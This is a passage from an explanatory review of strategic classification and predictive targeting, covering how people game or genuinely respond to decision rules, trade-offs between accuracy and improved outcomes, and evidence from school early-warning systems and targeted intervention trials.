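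Under these assumptions, a learned predictor can make no errors even if its cut-off is slightly wrong. Suppose that people succeed at a job if they score at least 0.60 on a skills test, and that anyone can truly raise their skill by up to 0.05. An employer that estimates the cut-off from past hires will almost always be slightly off, so ordinarily it can make its error small but not zero. If the lowest-scoring successful hire scored 0.63, the employer can set the cut-off there. Qualified applicants between 0.60 and 0.63 can study a little and pass. Those between 0.58 and 0.60 can also study and pass, and the studying makes them qualified. Applicants below 0.58 cannot reach the cut-off and remain unqualified, so the employer makes no mistakes. Any cut-off between 0.60 and 0.65 would also give zero error. This measure of error does not count the extra effort that already qualified applicants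 have to make.

Real improvement can also make learning harder. Suppose that people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 succeed, except at one unknown score in that range. If nobody could change their score, the exception wouldn't matter, because almost nobody has exactly that score. But suppose that people outside the range can move to any score, while people inside it can't move. If a classifier accepts the exceptional score, everyone outside the range may move there and fail, and that score almost certainly can't be identified from the records. Attias and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee an expected error below 25% in this case.

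They also construct a case that is learnable if people only game the classifier but not if they actually change. A real change, unlike gaming, can make a qualified person unqualified. They give the example of an athlete who trains for strength because selectors measure it and loses the endurance the event requires.

The answer depends on whether the decision-maker can safely be strict. Attias and colleagues show that learning works for any pattern of movement if the available rules are not too complex and are *intersection-closed*, meaning the overlap of any set of rules is also an available rule. Rules that set a minimum and a maximum for each feature have this property. The learner can then choose the strictest rule that accepts all known successes, and nobody will move to a position that it wrongly accepts.

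Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give the exact condition for a learner that must choose from a fixed class of rules. The class must be limited in complexity. Whenever the records contain at least one failure, the class must also contain a strictest rule that fits them, meaning one that accepts only people whom every other fitting rule also accepts.

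Without a fixed class, an even simpler method can work, in which the predictor accepts only people whose features exactly match those of a past success. It makes no errors if every qualified person can reach such a match, though it would make no sense if people couldn't change. Its error also falls as people become able to move further, whereas error would generally rise if they were gaming the predictor. However, the method can need a very large number of records, because when people are spread evenly over d features, the share within a distance r of a given point is proportional to r^d. With ten features, halving the distance that people can move therefore requires roughly a thousand times as many records.

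When outcomes are partly random, even the best possible rule makes some errors, since a well-prepared student may still fail. Sharma and Sun show that, for linear rules and certain well-behaved distributions, a strict classifier can match the best possible rule's error exactly, while ordinary learning only gets close to it.

Attias and colleagues also tested strictness on income, online-course and law-school data and on one artificial data set. They fitted a decision tree to each full data set, treated its predictions as the truth and simulated people's improvements. Models trained to avoid false acceptances often started with more errors than ordinary models, but their errors fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as people became able to change more. With ordinary models, new errors mostly cancelled out the gains, because some people changed in ways that led the model to accept them wrongly.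 Penalising false acceptances during training worked better than raising the acceptance threshold to 90% afterwards.

### Effort, uncertainty and knowledge of causes

The theorem's conditions fail for the lender in the first section, who scored applicants on creditworthiness alone. The lender's error rose from 0.25 to 0.27 even when every response was a real improvement. Repayment was certain only at a creditworthiness of 1, which most applicants could not reach.

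A high threshold still helps that lender. With a threshold of 0.7, applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 move up to 0.7 and repay 70% of the time. Rejected applicants then contribute 0.125 to the error, the movers 0.060, and those already above the threshold 0.045. The total of 0.23 is lower than before anyone responded, and no other threshold gives a lower error, but it is still far from zero. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem depends on a bounded ambiguous region and on people accepting the effort of leaving it. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same budget, and its result can't help someone whose outcome depends on a cause they can't change, such as age.

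Shrivastava and colleagues object that decision-makers often lack the knowledge to sort features into causes and proxies. They assume, as lookahead does, that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same after people respond. For a single feature, they prove that the best threshold under this assumption lies between the one that is most accurate before people respond and the stricter one that is best when people only game the rule. For the lender above, these are 0.5 and 0.7, and the best threshold is at the upper end. They also prove, for their class of linear rules, that the rule designed against gaming never has a higher error than the ordinary rule after people really improve. A decision-maker who can't predict how outcomes will change therefore has some reason to choose the stricter rule.

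In simulations of people's responses and the resulting outcomes, their method had the lowest error after response on four of five data sets. On US census income data, its error was 6.4%, against 19.5% for a method that anticipates only gaming and 40.6% for an ordinary classifier. But the researchers drew the new outcomes from a model fitted to the original records, so every feature with a positive weight in that model acted as a cause. The method therefore has the same weakness as lookahead when there are hidden confounders.

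A decision-maker that sorts its features into causes and proxies, by experiment or by assumption, may mislabel some of them. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested how much such mistakes matter by deliberately switching the labels of some features. Accuracy fell slowly as the number of wrong labels grew. When every label was wrong, accuracy on the fraud data dropped to the level of the method that anticipates only gaming, but on the spam data it stayed above that level. Discarding the mislabelled features reduced accuracy much more. A developer who is unsure about a feature may therefore lose more accuracy by leaving it out, as a purely causal model would require, than by keeping it under the wrong label.

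## The view that accuracy and improvement conflict

Keeping a proxy in a model makes its forecasts more accurate, but it also gives people a reason to spend effort on the proxy. Shavit and colleagues show that this conflict may be unavoidable when the decision-maker can't observe everything that affects the outcome, because the rule that forecasts best, the rule that helps people most and the rule that matches the true causes can be three different rules.

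People who hold this view accept that publishing rules can help. Car insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course, and if the course teaches people to drive safely, advertising the discount prevents accidents and the insurer's forecasts stay accurate. But the decision-maker can't assume that every feature affects outcomes the way the driving course does.

### Three aims for one rule

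In their model the decision-maker gives each person a score, much as an insurer sets a premium, instead of accepting or rejecting them. The outcome is a weighted sum of the person's features plus random noise:

y = w\*·x + noise.

The *true weights* w\* give the effect that changing each feature has on the outcome. The decision-maker sees only some of the features. It publishes weights w, which are zero for the features it can't see, and gives each person the score w·x.

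People change their features by taking actions, and one action can change several features at once. Buying a new car, for instance, may raise both the car's safety rating and the cost of replacing it. A matrix M records how much a unit of effort on each action changes each feature, including the hidden ones. If e lists the effort a person puts into each action, the cost to them is ½‖e‖², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A person who responds chooses e to maximise

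w·(x + Me) − ½‖e‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives e = Mᵀw, so their features change by MMᵀw. This change doesn't depend on their starting features x, so it is the same for everyone who responds. Only a share p of people respond.

The decision-maker might want any of three things from its rule:

- *Best outcomes* means the highest average outcome after people respond. A teacher has this aim if the main purpose of a test is to get students to learn the material.
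- *Lowest error* means the smallest average squared error after people respond. An insurer loses money if it sets its prices too low, and loses customers to competitors if it sets them too high.
- *True coefficients* means weights on the visible features that are as close as possible to the true ones. They help a decision-maker that expects its population to change unpredictably, or that wants to plan some other intervention.

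The average gain among people who respond is w\*·MMᵀw. Doubling every weight doubles this gain, so there is no best rule for outcomes unless the size of the weights is limited. Shavit and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to 1. The best rule for outcomes then has weights proportional to MMᵀw\*, with the weights on hidden features set to zero. This rule gives a feature a high weight if the actions people take to raise it greatly improve their outcomes, even when the improvement comes from a change the decision-maker never sees.

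### The car insurer's choice

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a hypothetical car insurer that knows whether customers own their car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce the cost of accidents, and each has a true weight of 1. Minivan drivers tend to drive defensively because many of them are parents.

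Customers can take two actions. A unit of effort spent buying a new car raises ownership by 1 and defensive driving by 2, because people want to protect their investment. A unit spent learning to ride a motorcycle raises the licence feature by 1 but lowers defensive driving by 2, because riders become more thrill-seeking.

An insurer that wants the best outcomes should give car owners a discount. Owning a car doesn't itself prevent accidents, but customers who buy one to get the discount start to drive more carefully. The insurer's forecasts become less accurate because existing owners also get the discount, though they are no safer than before.

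Driving a minivan is a useful feature for accurate forecasts because it identifies careful drivers, but nobody becomes a safer driver by buying a minivan to save on insurance.

An insurer that wants the true coefficients should put its weight on the motorcycle licence. Customers who respond by getting the licence gain 1 from it but lose 2 by driving more recklessly, so they become more likely to have an accident.

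The formula for the best outcomes gives a different rule from the one in the example, with a weight of 0.89 on ownership and −0.45 on the licence. This is the best rule of length 1 because a weight of 1 on ownership improves the outcome by 2, while a weight of 1 on the licence worsens it by 1. Under this rule, the insurer would charge people more for having a licence, even though the licence by itself makes them safer.

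The harm from the licence depends on a side effect that the insurer can't see. In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, the decision-maker observes every relevant feature, and the true weights and the rule's weights are all nonnegative. They prove that under these conditions a response can never make the expected outcome worse. The insurance example proves that the three aims can diverge when some features are hidden, but its numbers are made up, so we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

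### Two sources of error

Shavit and colleagues also explain where the error of a rule comes from. If a person's features change by d, the forecast minus the outcome is

(w − w\*)·x + (w − w\*)·d − noise.

Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives

error after response = E[((w − w\*)·x)²] + E[((w − w\*)·d)²] + 2E[((w − w\*)·x)((w − w\*)·d)] + noise variance.

The term with x alone is the error before response on the original population, excluding the noise. The term with d alone is the *response error*, which measures how badly the rule predicts the effect of people's changes on their outcomes. If the term with both x and d is zero, the error after response is the sum of the other two terms and the noise.

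That term is zero if the average product of each change and each feature is zero. Shavit and colleagues describe this condition as the changes and the features being uncorrelated, which is not quite enough. If they are only uncorrelated, the term equals twice the product of the rule's average error on the original population and its average error about the response. It is then zero if the features are measured from their averages, or if the rule was right on average before anyone responded.

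The condition also fails if people with low scores respond more than others. In the basic accept-or-reject game, only people just below the threshold move, so this simple split does not apply.

A weight that reduces one part of the error can increase the other. Putting weight on minivans reduces the insurer's error on its original customers, because minivan owners tend to drive carefully. It also increases the response error, because buying a minivan doesn't make anyone drive more carefully. The weight that best balances the two errors depends on how many customers respond.

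A developer who looks only at past records won't notice the response error. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, study a case where people can't change the hidden factor, such as a student's social background. They built artificial admissions data, modelled on the records of 1,000 real students, in which high school grades affect college grades but scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, do not. Ordinary regression still gave an estimated effect of about 0.05 points of college grade average for every 100 extra SAT points, because applicants from advantaged backgrounds had higher SAT scores and did better at college. A university that used those weights would reward test preparation that, in this data, doesn't improve students' college grades.

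### A worked case

An invented example shows how large the conflict can be. A university wants to forecast its applicants' first-year results, which equal their study plus their talent. It can observe study and an aptitude test score, but not talent. The score initially equals talent, but coaching can raise it without raising talent. Study and talent are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no noise.

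The university publishes a weight of a for study and b for the test. Half of the applicants respond. With the quadratic cost above, each of them raises their study by a and their test score by b. Their forecast therefore rises by a² + b², while their actual result rises by only a. The rule overestimates the effect of the response by

s = a² + b² − a.

The university can't tell who has responded, but it can refit the intercept, which is the constant it adds to every forecast. The best it can do is subtract s/2 from everyone. Forecasts are then too high by s/2 on average for those who responded and too low by s/2 for those who didn't, which gives

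error = (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + s²/4.

The average gain, including the half who don't respond, is a/2. For comparison, a university that ignored both features would have an error of 2. The table compares four rules, with rounded figures.

| Rule | Weights (study, test) | Error from original features | Error from the response | Total error | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (fitted to the original records) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
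| Most accurate after response | (0.895, 0.790) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.448 |
| Causal (study only) | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Best outcomes at the naive rule's length | (1.414, 0) | 1.172 | 0.086 | 1.257 | 0.707 |

The naive rule made no errors on the original applicants. Its error of 0.25 arises because applicants who respond to it raise their scores by 2 but their results by only 1. The university can halve this error by reducing both weights, but applicants then have less reason to study, and the average gain falls by about a tenth.

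Dropping the test makes the forecasts much worse, because the university no longer has any information about talent. The zero-error guarantee of Góis and colleagues doesn't help here, since talent still matters however much applicants study. Applicants also study no more than they did under the naive rule. In this model each feature has its own cost, so the effort they save on coaching doesn't go into studying.

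To get applicants to study more, the university has to put more weight on studying. Under the last rule in the table, applicants spend exactly as much effort as under the naive rule, but all of it goes into studying. The gain rises from 0.5 to 0.707, and the error is five times as large.

The naive rule's error also depends on only some of the applicants responding, because the university then can't distinguish a talented applicant from a coached one. If a share p respond, the error from the response is p(1 − p)s², which is largest when p is one half. With one applicant in ten responding, the naive rule's error would be 0.09. If all applicants responded alike, every score would rise by 2 and every result by 1. The university could then subtract 1 from each forecast and be exactly right again, even though everyone had been coached for the test.

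Accuracy would conflict with the best outcomes even if everyone responded. The naive rule would then have no error and an average gain of 1, while the last rule in the table would have an error of 1.17 and an average gain of 1.41.

### When the decision-maker can see every cause

Shavit and colleagues remark that when no feature is hidden, a single rule, the true weights, meets all three aims. The true weights do give the most accurate forecasts in that case, because they correctly predict both people's original outcomes and the effect of any change. But by the paper's formula, they give the best outcomes only if MMᵀw\* is proportional to w\*, which may not hold when some features are easier to change than others.

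Suppose two visible features affect the outcome equally, so the true weights are (1, 1)/√2, or about 0.71 each. For the same weight, people change the second feature four times as much as the first. If the decision-maker publishes the true weights, the first feature rises by 0.71 and the second by 2.83, which improves the outcome by 2.5. Among weight vectors of the same length, the one that improves the outcome most has weights of 0.24 and 0.97, and it improves the outcome by 2.92. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) make the same point more generally in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*. They note that the true weights are best for accuracy, but that it is often worth rewarding features that people find easy to improve.

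*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) treats accuracy and average outcomes as separate objectives in a similar linear model. The true weights in this model are perfectly accurate no matter how hard it is for people to change their features, but the best rule for outcomes depends on that difficulty. A decision-maker could therefore predict perfectly and still not know enough to choose the rule that helps people most.

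However, outcomes improve by 2.92 instead of 2.5 only because people work harder. Their total effort is 1.25 under the true weights and 1.91 under the other rule. If they put 1.91 of effort into the changes that the true weights encourage, their outcomes would improve by 3.09, so the true weights direct effort better. If everyone had a fixed amount of effort and always used all of it, the true weights would give the best outcomes too, because a person who maximises a score equal to their true outcome also maximises that outcome.

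This difference helps explain a disagreement in the literature. In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) model people as having a fixed budget. They find that accuracy and improvement don't conflict in the simple causal graphs used in most earlier work, which contain only the outcome and its direct causes. They do find a conflict in more general graphs, which can include features that are effects of the outcome.

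They use the example of admission to a PhD programme, where letters of recommendation are a result of research ability and not a cause of it. Such letters can still be a useful incentive, like the proxy in the rule that Miller and colleagues construct. Suppose a unit of effort spent on research skills raises an applicant's letters by 3, while a unit spent on charming the professors raises them by 1. If the squared efforts can sum to at most 1, an applicant judged only on letters would put 0.95 into research skills and 0.32 into charm. The applicant would achieve 95% of the greatest possible improvement, even though the university used only a proxy.

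When the decision-maker accepts or rejects people, the conflict can disappear. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers a linear rule that correctly identifies who is qualified. If the change people would make to pass it is a real improvement, everyone who moves to the threshold becomes qualified, and no other classifier, linear or not, does better.

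In *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, Xie and Zhang (2024) claim more broadly that accuracy and improvement can both be maximized, whatever people's costs, as long as the decision-maker can use the true function as its rule and people understand the rule well enough to respond to it exactly. Like Shavit and colleagues, they assume that people weigh the cost of a change against the score it brings. The example with gains of 2.5 and 2.92 meets the conditions of their theorem but contradicts it.

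Their work on curved functions is more convincing. They describe a company whose applicants can be underqualified or overqualified. An applicant with ability x, between 0 and 1, has a fitness for the job of 4x(1 − x), which is highest at 0.5. The company uses exactly this function as its score. All the applicants have an ability of 0.4 and know only that the score has a slope of 0.8 at that point. If a change of δ takes δ² of effort, they raise their ability by 0.4, to 0.8. This is well past the peak, so their fitness falls from 0.96 to 0.64. The score was exactly right both before and after the applicants responded, yet every one of them is worse off. More accuracy could not have helped, because the harm came from how little the applicants knew about the rule.

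### Weighing one aim against the other

A decision-maker that cares about both aims can choose the rule that minimises

error after response − λ × average gain,

where λ is the amount of extra squared error it would accept for one more unit of average outcome. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a credit scorer who values both accurate lending decisions and a high share of customers who repay.

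In the university's case, setting λ to 0 gives the most accurate rule in the table. Setting it to 1 gives weights of about 1.07 for study and 0.76 for the test, with an error of 0.168 and a gain of 0.534. This second rule has a lower error and a larger gain than the naive one, so a university that has never considered how applicants respond can start by improving accuracy and outcomes together.

After that, the university has to choose between a smaller error and a larger gain. With λ at 2, the weights are 1.22 and 0.72, the error is 0.280 and the gain is 0.609. These weights have almost the same length as those of the naive rule and of the rule with the best outcomes. Moving from there to the rule with the best outcomes would add another 0.10 to the gain and almost 1.0 to the error. In this case, the university can therefore get most of the possible improvement with a fairly small increase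 in error, and the conflict is severe only if it wants the rest.

Xie and Zhang looked for such trade-offs in data, with simulated responses. Their objective adds penalties for small improvements, for making anyone worse off and for underestimating people's current qualifications. Greater improvement slightly reduced accuracy on German credit records and an artificial data set, but caused no loss that they could see on income records from California. However, they measured accuracy on people's original features, which leaves out the response error, so their results can't show how much accuracy a decision-maker would lose once people had responded.

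Finding the best rule for a given λ can be difficult. The average gain is proportional to the weights, but the error is a fourth-degree function of them, and Harris and colleagues point out that it can have several low points even with only one visible feature. A search that always moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. In one of their simulations, a method that ignored the rule's effect on people's features and outcomes failed to reach the lowest point, while a method that accounted for this effect reached it.

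Shavit and colleagues prove that the search for the most accurate rule is manageable if the naive rule overestimates how much people's responses will improve their outcomes. In the university's case, a rule predicts the effect of the response correctly when a² + b² = a. These rules form a circle through (0, 0) and (1, 0) on a graph of the two weights. Rules outside the circle overestimate the effect, and the error there is *convex* (bowl-shaped), so a downhill search works. Rules inside it underestimate the effect, and the error there may have extra low points.

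The naive rule, (1, 1), lies outside the circle. Suppose the most accurate rule were inside it, and draw a straight line from that rule to the naive one. Where the line crosses the circle, the response error is zero. The error on the original population is also lower there than at the start of the line, because the naive rule minimises it. The rule at the crossing would therefore be more accurate than the supposed best rule, which is impossible. So the decision-maker can leave the inside of the circle out of the search, and can gather the information it needs by publishing several rules in turn.

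The same method works for the weighted sum if the rule that minimises the error on the original population minus λ times the gain also overestimates the effect of the response. In the university's case this rule has weights of 1 + λ/4 and 1, so the condition always holds.

When responding has benefits that the decision-maker doesn't see, like the careful driving of customers who buy a new car, the naive rule may underestimate the effect. The proof then no longer guarantees that a search will find the best compromise. Shavit and colleagues observe that an overestimate is easier to correct, because the decision-maker can reduce the weights that are too high. After an underestimate, it has to increase weights without knowing by how much.

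## The view that accuracy is the wrong target for helping people

In the three views so far, people see how a predictor scores them and change their own features. In schools and clinics, a teacher or doctor often looks at the score instead and decides what help to offer. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes an adviser at a public college who starts the term with a list of forty students the college's software has flagged as unlikely to finish. The software flagged one nineteen-year-old largely because of her postal code, her source of funding and her being the first in her family to attend college. The adviser can't change any of these facts, and they don't settle whether to offer her tutoring, money or something else.

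Liu and colleagues argue that a more accurate forecast would rarely solve this problem, because knowing who will drop out is different from knowing what would keep them enrolled. They quote an education researcher: "You don't improve things by predicting them better."

### Prediction value and action value

Their model has four parts:

- *Hidden states* are the conditions that determine a person's outcome, such as whether a student has enough money or has learned enough calculus.
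- *Measurements* are things the decision-maker can find out about those states, such as the result of a diagnostic test or a forecast of the outcome. It can afford only a limited number of them.
- *Actions* change a hidden state at a cost. Financial aid makes up for a lack of money, and tutoring for a lack of calculus.
- The *outcome* depends on the hidden states, and the decision-maker knows how.

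Each measurement M then has two values. Its *prediction value* depends on how accurately the decision-maker could forecast the outcome from M alone. Its *action value* is what the decision-maker gains by choosing the best action for each result of M:

V_act(M) = (average outcome with those actions) − (average outcome with no action) − (average cost).

The decision-maker can always do nothing, so the action value is never below zero.

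Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hidden states, such as whether a first-year student lacks money and whether the student lacks calculus. Suppose each student has a 25% chance of lacking money and, independently, a 25% chance of lacking calculus. Students return for a second year only if they lack neither. The college can take one action per student, at a cost of 0.5, and each extra student who returns is worth 1. Of 1,600 students, 900 lack neither, 300 lack only money, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both.

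The college can afford one measurement. The table shows what would happen under each of three options if the college gave aid to every student the measurement identifies.

| What the college learns about each student | Accuracy of the best forecast | Students who get aid | Gain minus cost | Action value per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they will return | 1 | 700 | 300 − 350 = −50 | 0 (better to do nothing) |
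| Whether they lack money | 0.8125 | 400 | 300 − 200 = 100 | 0.0625 |
| Whether they lack only money | 0.75 | 300 | 300 − 150 = 150 | 0.094 |

Aid keeps the same 300 students in every row, those who lack only money. The rows differ in how much aid the college wastes on students who leave anyway. With a perfect forecast, the college knows which 700 students will leave, but aid would keep fewer than half of them, too few to cover the cost. Tutoring all 700 would turn out just as badly, so the college does best to do nothing, even with a perfect forecast.

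Asking about money gives a worse forecast, because the college misses the 300 students who lack only calculus. But three quarters of the students it aids now return. The last measurement gives the worst forecast of the three, since it misses 400 of the 700 who will leave, but every student the college aids returns. Liu and colleagues call such a measurement *pivotal*, because it identifies people for whom changing one particular state would change the outcome.

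In this example, acting on the forecast is worthwhile only if each action costs less than about 0.43. At a cost of 0.1, the college would give aid to all 700 students predicted to leave and come out 230 ahead. But the forecast doesn't show which kind of help each student needs. Either of the other measurements would let the college give aid to some students and tutoring to the rest, so 600 would return instead of 300 and the college would come out 440 ahead.

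Some real measurements come close to being pivotal. In the United States, a student with a federal Pell grant has exceptional financial need and is in good academic standing, so money is likely what they lack. Similarly, a bull's-eye rash points to Lyme disease and its treatment, whereas a cough has many possible causes.

### The general theorem and its exception

Liu and colleagues prove that the college's problem is the normal case. Their theorem covers any number of hidden states, as long as each state and the outcome can only be good or bad. They call an action *sufficient* if it produces a good outcome for everyone, whatever their hidden states. If a sufficient action exists, no measurement has a higher action value than a perfect forecast. If none exists, some other measurement has a higher action value than the forecast, provided that acting has a cost and can help at least some people.

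The proof follows the college example. It starts with the best single action for people whose forecast is bad, then replaces the forecast with a measurement that flags only those in the group whom the action helps. The decision-maker helps the same people as before and no longer applies the action to the rest. When the action is sufficient, everyone with a bad forecast benefits from it, so there is no one to exclude.

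Even if some action would help each person, a forecast may not lead to better outcomes when the right action differs from person to person. Suppose that no student lacked both money and calculus. Each student who was going to leave would then stay if given the right help, either aid or tutoring, but the college still couldn't tell from the forecast which one to offer.

A second theorem deals with forecasts that the decision-maker combines with other measurements. Suppose that each action still costs 0.5 and that the college learns both whether students will return and whether they lack only money. It aids the 300 who lack only money and tutors the other 400 predicted leavers, of whom 300 return and 100 leave anyway, for a net gain of 250. If it replaced the forecast with a measurement of whether one action would be enough, it would no longer tutor those 100 and would gain 300. The forecast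 belongs in the best pair of measurements only under special conditions, for example if no student has both problems.

The model leaves out much of what makes real decisions difficult. A student's money troubles can be mild or severe, tutoring sometimes fails, and one student may need two kinds of help. Colleges also don't know exactly how hidden states determine the outcome. In the theorem, the decision-maker can measure any yes-or-no fact about the states without error, and every measurement uses the same amount of its budget. In practice, a college can often produce a forecast from records it already has, while finding out who lacks only money may take two separate surveys. The theorem therefore shows that a better measurement exists, but not that a college could obtain it or that the improvement would be worth the effort.

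### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin has used an accurate forecast to help students since 2012, when the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System. Each year the system estimates how likely every public school student in grades 5 to 8 is to graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. About 11% of students get a high-risk label and 6% a moderate one. The department recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first, and each school decides what help to give.

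Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students who were scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The system's AUC was 0.80, meaning a randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80% of the time. The scores were too pessimistic, but they ranked students well overall, though less well across groups. Among students with a true graduation rate of 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and other students about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first.

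The researchers used a *regression discontinuity design* to test whether the labels helped. Students just above and just below the cutoff for a high-risk label are almost identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label. The researchers compared 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, all in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The estimate for the moderate label compared with the low one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

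These results are consistent with no effect and also with a large one. An increase of 4.8 points would be about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also measures only the label's effect on students near the cutoff, so it can't show whether the system helped students with much lower scores, whom a school might have noticed anyway.

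An earlier US Department of Education trial was also discouraging. It randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help students labeled high-risk effectively, though they did not test this. Their main explanation is that at-risk students were already easy to identify. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that one can largely tell which students are at risk from their school's circumstances. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

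They tested this by training one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the full model and 68% for the school-based model. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that this advantage doesn't matter. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points whether that chance started at 61% or 68%, the state gains the same number of graduates with either model.

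This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study couldn't check directly. The school-based model also misses struggling students in good schools. But it gives the state more ways to act, since the state can reduce class sizes or repair buildings for a whole school but not for one student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting at the school level is "much more actionable".

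Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also say that a high-risk label should be a self-negating prophecy, because the school is supposed to prevent the predicted outcome. If the college in the earlier example gave aid to all 700 predicted leavers, 300 of them would return and the accuracy of its forecast would fall from 100% to 81%. An early-warning system that stays accurate for years may therefore have done little to change students' outcomes.

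### Targeting by risk and by benefit

Wisconsin's schools choose whom to help by their predicted risk. The alternative is to choose those whom the help would benefit most. Write Y(0) for a person's outcome without help and Y(1) for their outcome with it, where higher is better. Then, for people with features x,

- *risk targeting* helps those with the lowest E[Y(0) | x];
- *benefit targeting* helps those with the highest E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x].

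Nobody observes the same person's outcome both with and without the programme, so estimating the benefit reliably usually takes a randomized trial. Risk is much easier to estimate, because records from before the programme began are enough.

The same choice arises in marketing. Žliobaitė and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Predictive User Modeling with Actionable Attributes*, imagine a company that sends offers in blue or yellow envelopes. Each colour gets a 30% response rate overall, but women respond better to blue and men to yellow, so matching the colour to the customer raises the rate to 50%. They point out that the company doesn't need accurate forecasts for customers whose response doesn't depend on the colour.

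A large experiment at the City University of New York shows how badly risk targeting can go wrong. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two trials in which students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In the 2017 trial, with 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimated how much of that gain would have remained if the university had sent reminders to only half of the students.

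| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | One half |
| Those with the largest estimated benefit | 68% |
| Those with the largest benefit in a simple model based on predicted risk | About 75% |

The students who seemed to need reminders most benefited least from them. A text message can prompt someone who has nearly decided to apply, but it does little for someone who is far from applying or has left college. The simple model in the last row captures this by assuming that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. An increase in odds that raises one student's chance of applying from 50% to 56% would raise another's from 5% to only about 6%.

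That model's success also counts in favour of prediction. It used an accurate forecast of who would apply without a reminder, and the trial data then showed how the benefit varied with that forecast. The model did better than the more flexible method in the row above, which estimated each student's benefit directly from noisy data.

More accurate risk scores don't necessarily improve targeting. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) discusses an American programme that requires unemployed people to attend employment services if they are likely to stay on benefits for a long time. A 2003 study of the programme used a model that predicted time on benefits better than earlier models had, but found that the predicted time was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

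They also warn that many deployed systems don't estimate the risk people would face without help, because developers train them on records that include people who received help. If a school has always tutored its weakest readers, and the tutoring works, those readers will look safe in the records. An accurate model will then give them a low risk score, and a school that relies on the score may stop tutoring them.

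Benefit targeting has had less success when tested across several trials. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomized trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in four of the five, though the estimates were very uncertain. With the available features, benefit targeting clearly beat risk targeting only in the class-size trial. In the other trials, the data were too few or too uninformative to predict who would benefit.

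Sharma and Wilder then simulated much better estimates by letting the targeting rule use people's actual outcomes. Benefit targeting now did better in all five trials, and usually still did better when they biased the estimates by selectively removing records. No school or clinic can see outcomes in advance, so this result shows what better data might achieve rather than what they could do today.

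### When a risk score is enough

Defenders of risk scores can reply that many decision-makers have only one kind of help to offer and need to know who should get it. Liu, Raji and colleagues compare this to deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person needs only a forecast of rain, because they already know that an umbrella will keep them dry and that carrying it won't affect the weather. Liu, Raji and colleagues also give the example of a programme in Los Angeles that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a large sum of money. If the money almost always prevents homelessness, it is close to a sufficient action, and the theorem then supports using an accurate forecast, so the case for the forecast depends on how strong the evidence is that the money works.

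Risk scores can also help when resources are scarce. In the two-state example the college is allowed to aid nobody, but suppose it had to give out 100 grants. If it chose students at random, about 19 would return because of the grant. If it chose among those with a bad forecast, about 43 would, and if it asked who lacks money and chose among them, 75 would. A college that would otherwise hand out grants at random or in order of application may therefore gain a lot from a risk score, even if risk isn't the best thing to measure.

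A decision-maker may also want to help the people who are worst off, even if others would benefit more. Someone who faces a long spell of unemployment arguably has a stronger claim to support than someone who will soon find work. In Sharma and Wilder's simulations with good estimates, this preference generally justified risk targeting only if the decision-maker valued a gain for a person at the 75th percentile of risk more than four times as much as the same gain for a person at the 25th. Similarly, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing households in Kenya for cash grants only by how poor they were was unattractive unless the decision-maker had extremely redistributive preferences. An earlier version of the study (Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) cautioned that a planner who used simpler prediction models could have reached a different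 conclusion.

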